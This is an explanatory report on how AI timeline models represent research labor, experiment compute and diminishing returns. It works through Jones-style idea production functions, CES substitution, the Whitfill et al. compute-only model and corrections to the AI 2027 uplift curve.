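# How AI timeline models represent research labor, experiment compute and diminishing returns

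## How forecasts turn research inputs into algorithmic progress

AI timeline models are quantitative forecasts of when AI systems will reach a stated level of ability, such as doing all the coding at a leading AI company or carrying out AI research without human help. Several recent models start from the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) starts from a finding by METR, a research organisation that measures how well AI systems work on their own, that the 50% horizon on software tasks doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The simplest way to forecast is to extend that trend, guess what horizon an AI would need to replace a coding staff, and find the date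 when the trend reaches it.

Extrapolating the horizon trend by date assumes that whatever drove it will keep growing as before. AI Futures (2025), a forecasting group, gives two reasons to doubt this in presenting its AI Futures Model. Growth in computation ("compute") and staff may slow as companies run into limits on chips, energy, investment or recruiting, which would slow the trend. AI systems may also take over more of the research, which would speed it up. (The group also thinks that doublings of the horizon may get easier at long task lengths, but that concerns the horizon scale, not the research behind it.) To estimate either effect, a forecaster needs an account of how people and computers produce better algorithms.

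### From inputs to time horizon

Researchers and engineers, with whatever help AI gives them, supply research labor (L). Data centres supply experiment compute (E), the computation used to test ideas rather than to do the final training run or serve users. A modeler combines L and E into a single quantity, research effort, then uses an equation called an idea production function to turn research effort into growth of software efficiency (S). Software efficiency is how many times less training compute today's methods need than a reference year's methods for the same performance, and its growth is algorithmic progress. Multiplying S by the training compute (C) that a company spends on a model gives effective compute, which determines the time horizon. In timeline models that include automation, more capable AI also adds to L, creating a feedback loop.

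*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, an early 2025 essay on possible very fast AI-driven technological change, estimates that the training compute of notable frontier models grows by a factor of about 4.5 a year and the efficiency of training algorithms by a factor of about 3. Effective compute, the product of the two, grows by a factor of roughly 13.5 a year. Both estimates are uncertain. For training compute, the 90% interval on the 2022–2024 trend alone runs from 1.5 to 11.8 times a year.

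Whitfill and colleagues argue that the last link, from effective compute to horizon, follows a power law, in which each tenfold rise in effective compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor. They checked this on two families of openly released models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in training compute but share their training methods. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation in log horizon that remained after they allowed for model family and benchmark, and about 95% once they adjusted for training runs that had used compute inefficiently. They do not call the evidence decisive. The slope flattened somewhat at the top, most of the horizons were imputed from benchmark scores, and the check covered only two model families.

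Two forecasters who accept the same horizon data and the same compute projection can still predict different horizon growth if they disagree about whether algorithmic progress depends on experiment compute. A seven-month doubling time means that the horizon grows 3.3-fold a year. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold, each tenfold rise in effective compute lengthens the horizon about 2.9-fold. Suppose the growth of training compute then halves on a log scale, to 2.1-fold a year. If algorithms still improve threefold a year, the horizon's doubling time rises from seven months to about ten. But if algorithmic progress depends on experiment compute, and growth in experiment compute slows along with growth in training compute, software efficiency grows only 1.7-fold a year and the doubling time rises to fourteen months.

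### The Jones equation

The idea production function in these models comes from the economics of growth. In Paul Romer's 1990 model of an economy that grows by inventing things, the growth rate of the stock of ideas is proportional to the amount of research. With software efficiency in place of the stock of ideas, R for research input and k for a constant, that reads:

(dS/dt)/S = k·R

In Romer's growth model, doubling the number of researchers would permanently double the growth rate. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that this "scale effect" is inconsistent with the record of the industrialized countries and proposed a modified version of the model. His later review, *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021), describes the mismatch in the United States, where the number of researchers has grown considerably since the 1930s while productivity growth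 has stayed flat or declined.

The repair takes two changes. Research input goes in raised to a power λ, which is below 1 if people working at the same time partly duplicate one another. And the growth rate is divided by S^β, so that each further percentage gain costs more as S rises:

(dS/dt)/S = k·R^λ·S^(−β)

Multiplying both sides by S gives the form that most AI forecasts use:

dS/dt = k·S^(1−β)·R^λ

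Here λ is the parallelization exponent and β is the difficulty exponent. Forecasters care about percentage gains in efficiency, S, and these get harder as S rises whenever β is above zero. Absolute gains get harder only if β is above 1, because S is raised to the power 1−β. If β is 0.5, for example, a field whose efficiency is a hundred times its starting level gets ten times the absolute improvement from the same research, but only a tenth of the percentage improvement.

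Two cases in Jones's 2021 review show how to estimate β from data and how widely it varies. The density of transistors on chips grew by a steady 35% a year from the early 1970s, while the research effort behind it rose 18-fold. If β were zero, the growth rate would have risen 18-fold too. The data instead imply a β of about 0.2. For the productivity of the whole US economy, β is about 3, assuming λ is 1. The equation itself does not determine β for AI software.

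### Long-run growth and returns to research

Suppose that research input grows at a constant rate n, and write g for the growth rate of software efficiency, so that g = k·R^λ·S^(−β). Taking logs and differentiating gives the rate at which g itself changes:

(dg/dt)/g = λ·n − β·g

When g is below λn/β, the right-hand side is positive and progress speeds up. When g is above that value, S climbs so quickly that rising difficulty outruns rising input, and progress slows. Growth therefore settles where the two terms cancel:

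g = (λ/β)·n

The constant k and the size of the research force have both dropped out. A laboratory that doubles its staff once gets a burst of faster progress and a permanently higher S, but its growth rate then falls back. Sustained exponential progress in algorithms requires sustained exponential growth in research inputs. If R stops growing, S still rises as a power of time, but its percentage growth rate keeps shrinking.

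How soon the long-run result applies depends on how fast the inputs grow, because the gap between g and its long-run value shrinks at a rate of roughly λn. If an economy's research force grows by 1% a year and λ is 1, half the gap takes about seventy years to close. Jones can therefore hold that population growth ultimately drives growth in income per person while attributing only about 20% of US growth since 1950 to it. The rest came from temporary forces such as rising education and a rising share of people in research. Inputs to AI research grow much faster. If they triple every year and λ is 0.5, half the gap closes in about fifteen months. Whitfill and colleagues put this time on the order of months for AI and use the long-run formula directly. That seems reasonable while compute is growing quickly, but the formula becomes less accurate if input growth slows, because g then adjusts more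 slowly too.

The ratio λ/β is called returns to research (r). It is the percentage rise in software efficiency that eventually results from a 1% rise in cumulative research input. Rewriting the equation as d(S^β)/dt = β·k·R^λ shows that software efficiency depends on all the research to date, not just this year's. Each doubling of the cumulative total brings r doublings of S, so efficiency quadruples if r is 2 and rises by about 41% if r is 0.5. With λ at 1, the figures above give an r of around 5 for chip density and around a third for the US economy.

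Once AI does the research, better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, so research input may grow in proportion to S. If labor is the only input that matters, each doubling of S then takes less time than the one before when r is above 1, and more time when r is below 1. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe the evidence on whether r is above 1 for AI software as imperfect and mixed.

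### Combining labor and compute

So far R has been one number, though AI research runs on people and on chips. The usual way to combine them is a CES function, short for constant elasticity of substitution. In Whitfill and Wu's version, rewritten with ρ:

R = [γ·E^ρ + (1−γ)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to labor. The parameter ρ sets how easily one can replace the other, which the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), expresses more intuitively. The inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1, so plenty of one can make up for a lack of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce input limits output. Setting σ = 1, or equivalently ρ = 0, gives the Cobb-Douglas function, R = E^γ·L^(1−γ).

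A hypothetical laboratory gives equal weight to labor and experiment compute. Both start at 1, so research effort is also 1. Labor then increases while experiment compute stays the same.

| σ | ρ | Effort when labor rises 10-fold | Effort when labor rises 1,000-fold | Ceiling as labor grows without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| infinite (perfect substitutes) | 1 | 5.5 | 500 | none |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.3 | 266 | none |
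| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 0 | 3.2 | 32 | none |
| 0.8 | −0.25 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | −∞ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Adding labor alone can raise research effort only up to a ceiling if σ is below 1, but without limit if σ is 1 or more. Modelers argue over this qualitative difference, which is nearly invisible when the increase in labor is small. A tenfold rise in labor multiplies effort by 2.7 when σ is 0.8 and by 3.2 when σ is 1, a difference too small to plausibly detect in any existing data on AI companies. With a thousandfold rise, effort is almost four times as high when σ is 1 as when it is 0.8, and the gap keeps widening as labor grows. Forecasts of automated research involve these larger increases.

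The weights also matter, and a low labor weight can look like a low elasticity. A Cobb-Douglas function with a labor weight of 0.25 gives about 1.8 for a tenfold rise in labor, the same as the row for σ = 0.5. For a thousandfold rise, the Cobb-Douglas function gives 5.6, while the function with σ = 0.5 gives 2.0. Asking researchers only how much ten times the staff would help therefore can't distinguish between the two.

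### Three reasons why ten times the people do not give ten times the progress

Scarce compute, crowded parallel work and rising difficulty all make research less productive than you would expect from the number of researchers. They enter the equations in different places and have different remedies, though discussions of AI timelines often group them under "diminishing returns".

If a laboratory suddenly grows from 100 researchers to 1,000 but keeps the same chips, its researchers have to wait for compute. σ and the weights describe this shortage of a complementary input. Adding enough chips removes the shortage, because in the CES function above, multiplying both labor and compute by ten multiplies effort by exactly ten, whatever the value of σ.

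Even with ten times as many chips, the laboratory's thousand researchers still duplicate one another's work and try things that a colleague's result next month would have ruled out. The parameter λ measures this loss, which comes from doing the work at the same time. If λ is 0.5 and we ignore β, 1,000 people working for one year accumulate about a third as much research as 100 people working for ten years, even though both groups work the same number of person-years and have compute in proportion to their size.

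Research gets harder as S rises, and β measures this effect. The effect does not depend on the mix of inputs or the schedule. Spreading the work over a longer time does not bring back easy discoveries that researchers have already made.

One calculation can combine all three effects. Suppose the original laboratory gets ten times the staff but no new chips, with Cobb-Douglas inputs weighted equally and λ and β both at 0.5. Research effort rises only 3.2-fold because compute stays fixed. The exponent λ reduces that to a 1.8-fold increase in the growth rate of S. If the inputs then stay at their new level, β gradually lowers the growth rate as S rises, returning it to its old value once S has risen 3.2-fold.

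Models also differ in where they apply the parallelization penalty. Whitfill and Wu raise the combined research effort to the power λ, so doubling both people and chips less than doubles the pace of progress. The AI Futures Model applies its λ to coding labor alone, before combining labor with compute, and has a separate exponent for compute. A λ of 0.5 therefore means different things in the two models and is only useful if the reader knows which input it applies to.

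### Where the equations came from

Forecasters used this approach before anyone had measured time horizons. Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model began with an estimate of the effective compute needed to train AGI, meaning AI that can match people across essentially all cognitive work. Earlier forecasts had based such estimates on the computing power of the human brain. According to AI Futures, Davidson added the effect of AI speeding up its own development before it reaches AGI. The model divides software and hardware research into many tasks, and AI automates a growing share of them as effective compute rises from the level needed to automate 20% to the level needed to automate all. The automated share, experiment compute and the compute that runs the AI workers together determine the inputs to research. A Jones-type growth equation then converts those inputs into software efficiency. *How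 quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Davidson and Houlden, notes that the 2023 model also covers hardware research and increased spending on compute.

*GATE* (Epoch AI, 2025), the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, simulates AI and the world economy. It uses Davidson's idea of a threshold and a gap below it. Automation stays at its starting level until effective compute comes within a set distance of the threshold, then rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute until it reaches 100%. For software, GATE uses the Jones equation with research spending in dollars as the input, so it doesn't have to track labor and compute separately. Anyone who thinks human researchers are the bottleneck can lower λ to get more cautious results. Unlike the basic equation, GATE makes growth in software efficiency shrink toward zero as efficiency nears an assumed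 physical maximum.

The weak point of both models was the threshold, which rested on comparisons with the brain or on guesswork. Faster growth in the inputs also moved their dates. Davidson's preferred settings gave AGI in 2040, but AI Futures reports that the same model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s with updated figures for compute and algorithms. AI Futures' own model kept the research equations and replaced the brain-based threshold with an extrapolation of METR's time horizon data. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) also keeps the Jones equation, but it drops the time horizon and links effective compute directly to the share of research tasks AI can do.

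### Notation

The original papers define their symbols differently, so readers who consult them will need to check each one. In the AI Futures Model, α is the weight on experiment compute. METR uses α for the exponent on labor and ζ for the exponent on compute, so α + ζ corresponds to λ, the exponent on combined effort, and α/(α + ζ) is labor's weight. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues use α for labor's weight inside a Cobb-Douglas function, which they then raise to the power λ.

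The models use some of the same symbols for different quantities. σ is an elasticity of substitution in Whitfill and Wu, an S-shaped curve in METR's formula for automation, and a measure of how strongly ideas raise the output of goods in Jones's 2021 review. φ stands for 1 − β in Jones and in Whitfill and Wu, where a higher value makes further progress easier, but for β itself in *GATE*, where a higher value makes progress harder. E is experiment compute in one paper and effective compute in another.

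The rest of this report uses the following symbols, even where a source uses different ones. S is software efficiency, C is training compute, E is experiment compute and L is research labor. The elasticity of substitution is σ, and its companion parameter is ρ. The penalty on parallel work is λ, the difficulty exponent as defined in the equation above is β, and r is λ/β.

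## Models with one research input: labor alone or experiment compute alone

A forecaster can avoid deciding how labor and experiment compute combine by leaving one of them out. Two horizon-based forecasts from 2025 did this. In the model behind AI 2027, a scenario that AI Futures published in April, software progress depends on labor alone, and AI can multiply that labor. The model that Whitfill and colleagues published in November uses only experiment compute, so adding researchers does not speed up software progress. Past data do not easily rule out either choice, because staff and compute have both grown steadily.

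### Labor alone: the AI 2027 horizon model

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when a "superhuman coder" will arrive. It defines this as an AI system that a company could use 5% of its compute to run as 30 agents for each of its research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The definition covers implementing experiments but not choosing them.

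The simpler of their two methods extends the horizon trend. It starts from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, METR's figure for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Lifland's median guess was that a superhuman coder needs a horizon of ten working years of 2,000 hours each. That is 80,000 times as long, or a little over 16 doublings, which take 73 months at 4.5 months per doubling. Making the system cheap and fast enough adds another four. The total is 77 months of progress at the pace of 2024, before any help from AI. (Jurkovic's threshold of a month and a half of work needs only ten doublings. Both forecasters also gave 40–45% weight to a faster-than-exponential trend, but that choice concerns the horizon scale and not the research process.)

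AI assistance then shortens the wait. The forecasters estimated uplift to software progress, meaning how many times faster software improves than it would without AI, at two points. They put it at about 1.1 in early 2025. For the arrival of a superhuman coder, Lifland's median was 8.5 and Jurkovic's was 5.5. These are guesses with wide ranges, and Lifland's 80% interval runs from 2.5 to 40. Between the two points, uplift rises exponentially with f, the share of the gap that AI has already crossed:

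uplift = 1.1 × (8.5/1.1)^f

At the halfway point, this gives an uplift of 3.06. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that software accounted for half of AI progress in 2024 and training compute for the other half. AI assistance speeds up only the software half, so the overall pace is the average of the uplift and 1. This pace starts at 1.05, reaches about 2 at the halfway point and ends at 4.75.

Adding up the time spent at each pace reduces the 77 months to about 40. Counting from April 2025, this moves the arrival of the superhuman coder from autumn 2031 to summer 2028. This simplified result is close to the September 2028 date that AI Futures gives for exponential horizon growth with median parameters. The uplift term removes almost half of the original wait, so the treatment of research matters a great deal even in a model that looks like a simple trend extrapolation.

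### The case for leaving out experiment compute

The uplift formula has no term for experiment compute, but the forecasters allowed for it when they chose the uplift figures. Thirty times as many agents working thirty times as fast would supply at least 900 times the coding labor of the existing engineers, yet Lifland expected them to speed up software progress only 8.5-fold. Lifland and Jurkovic made a similar allowance for weaker systems. They thought that AI able to match the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine learning research tasks, might raise many researchers' productivity by 50%, but guessed that algorithmic progress might speed up by only 15% because of compute bottlenecks.

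Another argument for the shortcut is that, if experiment compute keeps growing at its usual rate, the historical pace of software progress already includes its contribution. A forecaster can then multiply that pace by an estimate of what AI adds. Estimating one overall multiplier by judgment may even be more reliable than using a formula with several parameters that nobody has measured well.

The shortcut fails when experiment compute departs from its past trend. For example, the second method in the same forecast, which adds up estimated gaps between benchmark performance and real coding work, halves the pace of compute scaling from 2029 but applies the slowdown only to the training-compute half of progress. Software continues to improve as if the supply of chips for experiments were unchanged. A fixed multiplier also can't show whether a superhuman coder would help more at a company with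 abundant chips than at one with few.

### What a permanent doubling of research effort buys

A more basic problem is that the April model multiplied the growth rate of software efficiency by the uplift, so if AI made research twice as fast and then never improved again, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. AI Futures acknowledged in December 2025 that the model contained this assumption and that its makers had not noticed. In the Jones equation, this is equivalent to setting β to zero for AI's contribution, which means further percentage gains never become harder.

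The size of the error is easiest to see with λ and β both equal to 1. The Jones equation then reduces to

dS/dt = k·R

so the absolute gain in software efficiency each year is proportional to that year's research effort. Suppose S triples every year. To sustain this, research effort must triple every year too. Now AI doubles research effort once, at time zero, and effort afterwards continues to triple annually from its new level. Efficiency follows

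S(t) = S(0) × (2·3^t − 1)

instead of S(0) × 3^t. Dividing one by the other gives a ratio of 2 − 3^(−t), which starts at 1 and approaches 2.

| Years after effort doubles | S relative to the path without uplift | Growth rate relative to the old rate | Lead over the old path | Lead in the April 2025 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.42 | 1.41 | 0.32 years | 0.5 years |
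| 1 | 1.67 | 1.20 | 0.46 years | 1 year |
| 2 | 1.89 | 1.06 | 0.58 years | 2 years |
| 3 | 1.96 | 1.02 | 0.61 years | 3 years |
| long run | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.63 years | grows without limit |

The two approaches agree at first, since growth doubles in both. After a year, the growth rate in the corrected version is only 20% above normal. In that version, a permanent doubling of effort eventually makes software efficiency twice as high as it would have been, and no higher. If efficiency normally triples each year, a doubling takes log 2/log 3 = 0.63 years, so the extra effort puts progress ahead by seven and a half months in total.

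If uplift instead doubled every year, research effort and software efficiency would both grow sixfold a year rather than threefold, for as long as the doubling continued. The long-run speedup in software progress therefore depends on how fast uplift grows, because the level of uplift affects only how far ahead software is.

The correction is large for Lifland's figures. Uplift rises 7.7-fold between early 2025 and the superhuman coder. With λ and β at 1, this eventually makes software efficiency 7.7 times higher, which is equivalent to 1.9 years of software progress. Because software is half of overall progress, the correction reduces the time saved from three years to less than one. Uplift would save more time if difficulty, β, were lower. With β at 0.5, for instance, one doubling of effort eventually quadruples software efficiency, which is equivalent to 1.26 years of software progress.

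The April forecast already treated human researchers roughly correctly. In their second method, Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that the research workforce would begin to grow more slowly if no superhuman coder arrived by about 2028, and they halved the pace of human-driven progress. In the Jones equation, slower workforce growth leads to slower growth in software efficiency. The forecast thus tied human-driven progress to the growth rate of labor but AI-assisted progress to the amount of labor, which is inconsistent.

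Although labor is its only research input, that second method also needs an assumption about whether AI labor multiplies human labor or adds to it. If AI has tripled the pace of software progress and the human contribution then halves, the pace falls to 1.5 times its original level under multiplication and 2.5 times under addition. The forecasters used the geometric mean of the two, about 1.9, but gave no evidence for that choice.

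Lifland added diminishing returns in May 2025, a month after publication, and credits the update to suggestions from an outside reader, Peter Johnson. The revised model combines labor and compute into research effort, whereas the earlier version used labor alone. It applies the AI multiplier to that effort and assumes that each doubling of total effort brings the same amount of progress. This change alone pushed back the horizon method's median forecast by 13 months.

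### Outside criticism of the uplift curve

The missing diminishing returns affect how much software progress a given uplift produces. In June 2025, the pseudonymous blogger titotal criticized the uplift estimates themselves. The blogger ran the April model backward in time and found that it implied past multipliers below 1, which would mean that AI had been slowing research down compared with having no AI. These multipliers also contradicted the forecasters' own guesses about how much earlier AI systems had helped.

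With a starting value of 1.1, the formula's curve falls below 1 when f is about −0.05, which is less than four months of progress before the starting date. The forecasters evidently did not intend this.

In their reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the forecasters conceded the point and put it down to a bug. Lifland had meant to interpolate the uplift minus 1, meaning the percentage by which AI speeds up research, and then add the 1 back:

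uplift = 1 + 0.1 × (7.5/0.1)^f

He reasoned that going from an X% speedup to a 2X% speedup should be about equally difficult for every X. This curve never falls below 1, however far back it is extended. The two versions have the same endpoints but differ widely in between.

| Share of the gap crossed | Uplift as coded | Uplift as intended |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 25% | 1.83 | 1.29 |
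| 50% | 3.06 | 1.87 |
| 75% | 5.10 | 3.55 |
| 100% | 8.50 | 8.50 |

According to the reply, this fix alone shifts the median date by about nine months. The simplified calculation above gives a similar difference of ten months, since the intended curve reduces the 77 months to 50 rather than 40. Most of the difference comes from the first half of the gap, where the bug gave systems far short of a superhuman coder a large effect on research.

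The forecasters rejected most of titotal's other criticisms and argued that an imperfect model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. To check the repaired curve, they collected estimates from six people, themselves included, of how much past AI systems had sped up research, with GPT-2's speedup set to 1. They report that the backward projection now looks much better. This is weak support, because the estimates are opinions and some came from the people who built the model. The check does show that the repaired curve, unlike the original, matches what its makers believed.

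Even the intended curve probably overstated uplift. AI Futures later compared the April model's uplift before the superhuman coder milestone with that of its December 2025 model, which derives uplift from explicit assumptions about labor and compute. The bug explained only about half of the difference. The rest came from the interpolation method, which gave partly capable AI more influence than the newer equations do.

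### Experiment compute alone: why horizon growth follows compute growth

Whitfill and colleagues instead use experiment compute as the only input to algorithmic progress. They argue that compute, not labor, may be the main bottleneck. If researchers already have more promising ideas than they have chips to test, adding human researchers or AI workers will change little. They call the assumption contestable and say they make it partly because it simplifies the relationship between compute and horizon.

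The derivation begins with a time horizon H that depends on effective compute through some function F:

H = F(S·C)

Whitfill and colleagues assume nothing about F at this stage except that it is smooth. Write ε for the percentage rise in the horizon that a 1% rise in effective compute brings, and g for a growth rate, with a subscript for the quantity that is growing. Because effective compute is a product, its growth rate is the sum of the growth rates of S and C. Therefore

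g_H = ε·(g_C + g_S)

Next they need g_S. They use the Jones equation with experiment compute in place of general research effort:

dS/dt = k·S^(1−β)·E^λ

In the long run this gives g_S = r·g_E, where r is λ/β as before. Substituting it into the previous equation yields

g_H = ε·(g_C + r·g_E)

Compute therefore affects the horizon through two routes. More training compute produces a more capable model directly, and more experiment compute produces better algorithms, which raise effective compute further. If a company divides its research compute between training and experiments in constant proportions, both grow at the same rate g, and

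g_H = ε·(1 + r)·g

From 2019 to 2025, the horizon and research compute each grew at a roughly constant rate. If r is also constant, ε must have been constant too, since it is the only remaining term. If ε stays the same in future, horizon growth will be proportional to compute growth, so halving compute growth would halve horizon growth.

The economy of this result is the best argument for the compute-only model. A forecaster does not need to know ε, λ or β separately, because past growth already reveals their combined effect:

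future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth)

Whitfill and colleagues estimated the ratio between compute growth and horizon growth using OpenAI, the company with the best data on both. They estimated its research compute spending for 2018–2025 from its tax filings as a nonprofit and from data collected by Epoch AI, a research group, then converted dollars into computation. The conversion requires guesses about which chips the company used, what they cost and how fully it used them. Compute and horizon grew at nearly the same rate. OpenAI's own projections show spending growth slowing after about 2028, and applying the ratio to them moves the predicted dates of some long-horizon milestones back by years.

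### What the historical fit leaves open

Two straight trends do not establish that one causes the other. If staff alone drove algorithmic progress, the horizon would still have risen exponentially and in step with compute, because staff has also grown fairly steadily. But if compute growth halved, algorithms would keep improving as before, and horizon growth would fall by about 29% instead of 50% on the growth rates used earlier. Data from a period when no input slowed cannot distinguish the two explanations.

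The assumption of constant proportions between training and experiments also matters. Whitfill and colleagues derive the error that results from dropping it. If C and E are growing at different rates, the term (1 + r)·g misses an amount equal to

(experiment share − r × training share) × (g_C − g_E)

The error disappears if the two kinds of compute grow equally fast, or if the experiment share equals r times the training share. The paper treats both conditions as plausible. However, elsewhere it puts training at only a tenth of research compute and uses an r of 0.95 for OpenAI. On those figures the experiment share is 0.9 and r times the training share is about 0.1, so the second condition is far from true and the result depends on the two kinds of compute growing equally fast.

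This lets companies partly offset a slowdown. A company that raised training's share of its research compute from 10% to 20%, with the total unchanged, would double its training compute and lose a ninth of its experiment compute. With r at 0.95, effective compute would eventually be about 1.8 times higher than without the shift. This one-time gain cannot replace sustained growth, but during a slowdown of a few years it could make the horizon grow faster than the proportional rule implies.

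### The test on Llama and Qwen

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether ε is constant using the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Small and large models in the same family differ in C but have approximately the same S. If ε is constant, plotting log horizon against log training compute should give a straight line within each family, with the same slope for every family.

For Llama, they ran METR's tasks directly, though less carefully than METR normally does. For other models, they inferred horizons from benchmark scores. This gave 30 data points spanning about four orders of magnitude of training compute. The fit with a shared slope had an R² of 0.906, where 1 would mean perfectly straight lines with identical slopes.

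The lines may level off at the top because Meta trained the 8, 70 and 405 billion parameter versions of Llama 3.1 on the same body of text, so some of the largest model's extra compute was probably wasted. Developers have likely kept the ratio of data to parameters closer to constant in the models that METR tracks. To correct for this difference, Whitfill and colleagues used the Chinchilla scaling law, a published formula, to estimate how well each model had learned its training text. They then calculated the least compute that could have achieved the same result with an ideal mix of data and parameters. This adjustment raised the R² to 0.949.

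Some curvature remained, and letting ε decline as compute rises improved the fit again, to 0.972. A declining ε means that each further increase in the horizon takes more compute, so a slowdown causes even longer delays than in the main forecast. The historical trend gives some reason to doubt this version. If ε had been falling while compute grew steadily, horizon growth should have slowed between 2019 and 2025. Growth did not slow, and AI Futures observes that it seems to have sped up since 2024. Either the flattening within the two families is partly an artifact, or something outside the model compensated for it.

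With the adjusted data, the estimated ε is about 0.45, so doubling the horizon requires about 4.6 times as much effective compute. This estimate also allows a rough calculation of algorithmic progress. Dividing the horizon's growth rate by ε gives the growth rate of effective compute, and subtracting the growth rate of training compute leaves the growth rate of S. The result is a 3.5-fold improvement a year, with a 95% interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold. It is close to an earlier estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) but, unlike that estimate, includes improvements made after a model's initial training. However, the calculation applies a slope from two families of open models to the whole industry.

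The test supports the link between effective compute and horizon, but it provides no evidence about what produces better algorithms because it keeps algorithms fixed. Someone who believes labor drives software progress could accept all 30 data points and the estimate of ε. Whitfill and colleagues note that the observations do not distinguish their model from others in which ε is constant.

### Adding labor to the compute-only model

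In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues relax their central assumption. They combine the two inputs with a Cobb-Douglas function, E^γ·L^(1−γ). Following the same steps as before, the growth of the horizon becomes

g_H = ε·[(1 + r·γ)·g + r·(1−γ)·g_L]

For OpenAI, they use estimates by Ho and Whitfill (2025) that give labor a weight of 0.67 and experiment compute 0.33, with r at 0.95. They also use an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year. With these values, halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, so they conclude that including staff growth changes their predictions little.

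This looks surprising at first, since labor has twice the weight of experiment compute. The formula shows why. The coefficient on compute growth is 1.31, of which 1 comes from larger training runs and only 0.31 from experiments. The coefficient on labor growth is 0.64. Compute also grows much faster than staff. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, training accounts for about 66% of the growth in the horizon, experiment compute for 21% and labor for 13%. (On those figures, halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by 43%, close to the paper's rounded result.)

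Labor's contribution is small because OpenAI has added staff more slowly than chips. The appendix therefore supports the compute-only shortcut while people do the research. If the same investment pays for both staff and chips, the shortcut may be even better than the 45% indicates, because hiring and chip purchases would slow together. When compute and labor growth both halve, horizon growth halves exactly, as in the main model.

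Automation would remove the condition that makes the approximation work. Suppose that AI workers caused research labor to grow tenfold a year instead of 1.6-fold, while compute growth halved. With the appendix's parameters, the horizon would grow about 8% faster than before the slowdown. In the main model, which omits labor, horizon growth would still fall by half. The two versions give nearly the same results under today's staffing trends, but opposite results in the situation that matters most for forecasts of automated research.

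The main model also rules out by assumption a software-only acceleration, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without additional chips. With experiment compute as the only input, even unlimited AI labor cannot speed up research, so no estimate of r could make this acceleration possible. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and say that their model applies only if the compute bottleneck is a good approximation, or until such an acceleration begins.

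In the appendix's equation, if chips are fixed and AI labor grows in proportion to software efficiency, progress accelerates only when r multiplied by labor's weight is above 1. The OpenAI estimates are 0.95 for r and 0.67 for labor's weight. Their product is 0.64, so each round of improvement would be slower than the last. With the same labor weight, progress would accelerate if r were above about 1.5.

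## The AI Futures Model: coding labor and experiment compute as mild complements

The appendix by Whitfill and colleagues treats research labor as a single quantity. The AI Futures model of December 2025 splits it into coding, which is the work of implementing experiments, and research taste, which is skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. The model combines coding with experiment compute in a CES function that makes them mild complements, then multiplies the result by taste. A company short of chips therefore gains little from more coding, but the shortage doesn't reduce its proportional gain from better taste.

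AI Futures reports that in most of its simulations, most progress toward AGI comes from software, so its results depend heavily on these equations. The equations form the usual feedback loop, except that effective compute determines AI's research taste as well as its coding ability.

| Step | Formula | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Share of coding tasks AI can do | S-shaped curve in the logarithm of C × S | 100% at the Automated Coder level |
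| Labor on coding task i | L_i = H_i + η_i·A_i | η_i = 0 until AI can do the task |
| Total coding labor | L = [average of L_i^ρ over all tasks]^(1/ρ) | ρ = −2 |
| Experiment throughput | X = [γ·(E^ζ)^ρ + (1−γ)·(L^λ)^ρ]^(1/ρ) | λ = 0.5, ζ = 0.65, ρ = −0.155 |
| Research effort | R = T·X | T = 1 for the median researcher |
| Software efficiency | dS/dt = S^(1−β)·R | β = 0.315 |

Here H_i is human labor on a task, A_i is the compute that runs AI coders on it, and η_i is how much labor each unit of that compute supplies. T is research taste. ρ has two values because the model uses one CES function to combine coding tasks and another to combine coding with experiment compute. The defaults are those published with the model, and most are Lifland's medians. Users can change them on the model's website.

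### From effective compute to coding labor

The model uses the time horizon only to set the effective compute that an Automated Coder needs. The modelers convert the trend of horizon against release date into a trend of horizon against effective compute, then extend it until the horizon reaches the length they think full coding automation requires. Lifland sets that length at roughly 125 years of human work. One critic considered even three years far more than AI would need to shift the bottleneck from coding to experiments and taste. A co-author agreed that 125 years was excessive for that purpose and uses a lower figure himself.

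AI Futures defines an Automated Coder as an AI that, given 5% of a present-day company's compute, could replace all its human coders without slowing the work, assuming those coders had no AI help. Below that level, AI can do only some coding tasks, and the share it can do follows an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of effective compute. Two conditions determine the curve. It must reach 100% at the Automated Coder level, and it must match the modelers' estimate that AI help at the start of 2026 was equivalent to having 1.8 times as many coders.

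By default the curve levels off at 105%, as METR points out. It therefore reaches full automation of coding at a finite level of effective compute, whereas a curve that leveled off at 100% would approach full automation without ever reaching it.

In the model, AI keeps improving at a task after it first becomes able to do it. The labor that each unit of compute supplies on task i, η_i, starts at an initial value and then rises as a power of effective compute. AI therefore supplies far more labor per unit of compute on tasks it took over early than on tasks it has just learned. The model also allocates human coders and AI compute optimally across tasks, so people leave the tasks that AI does well and concentrate on the rest.

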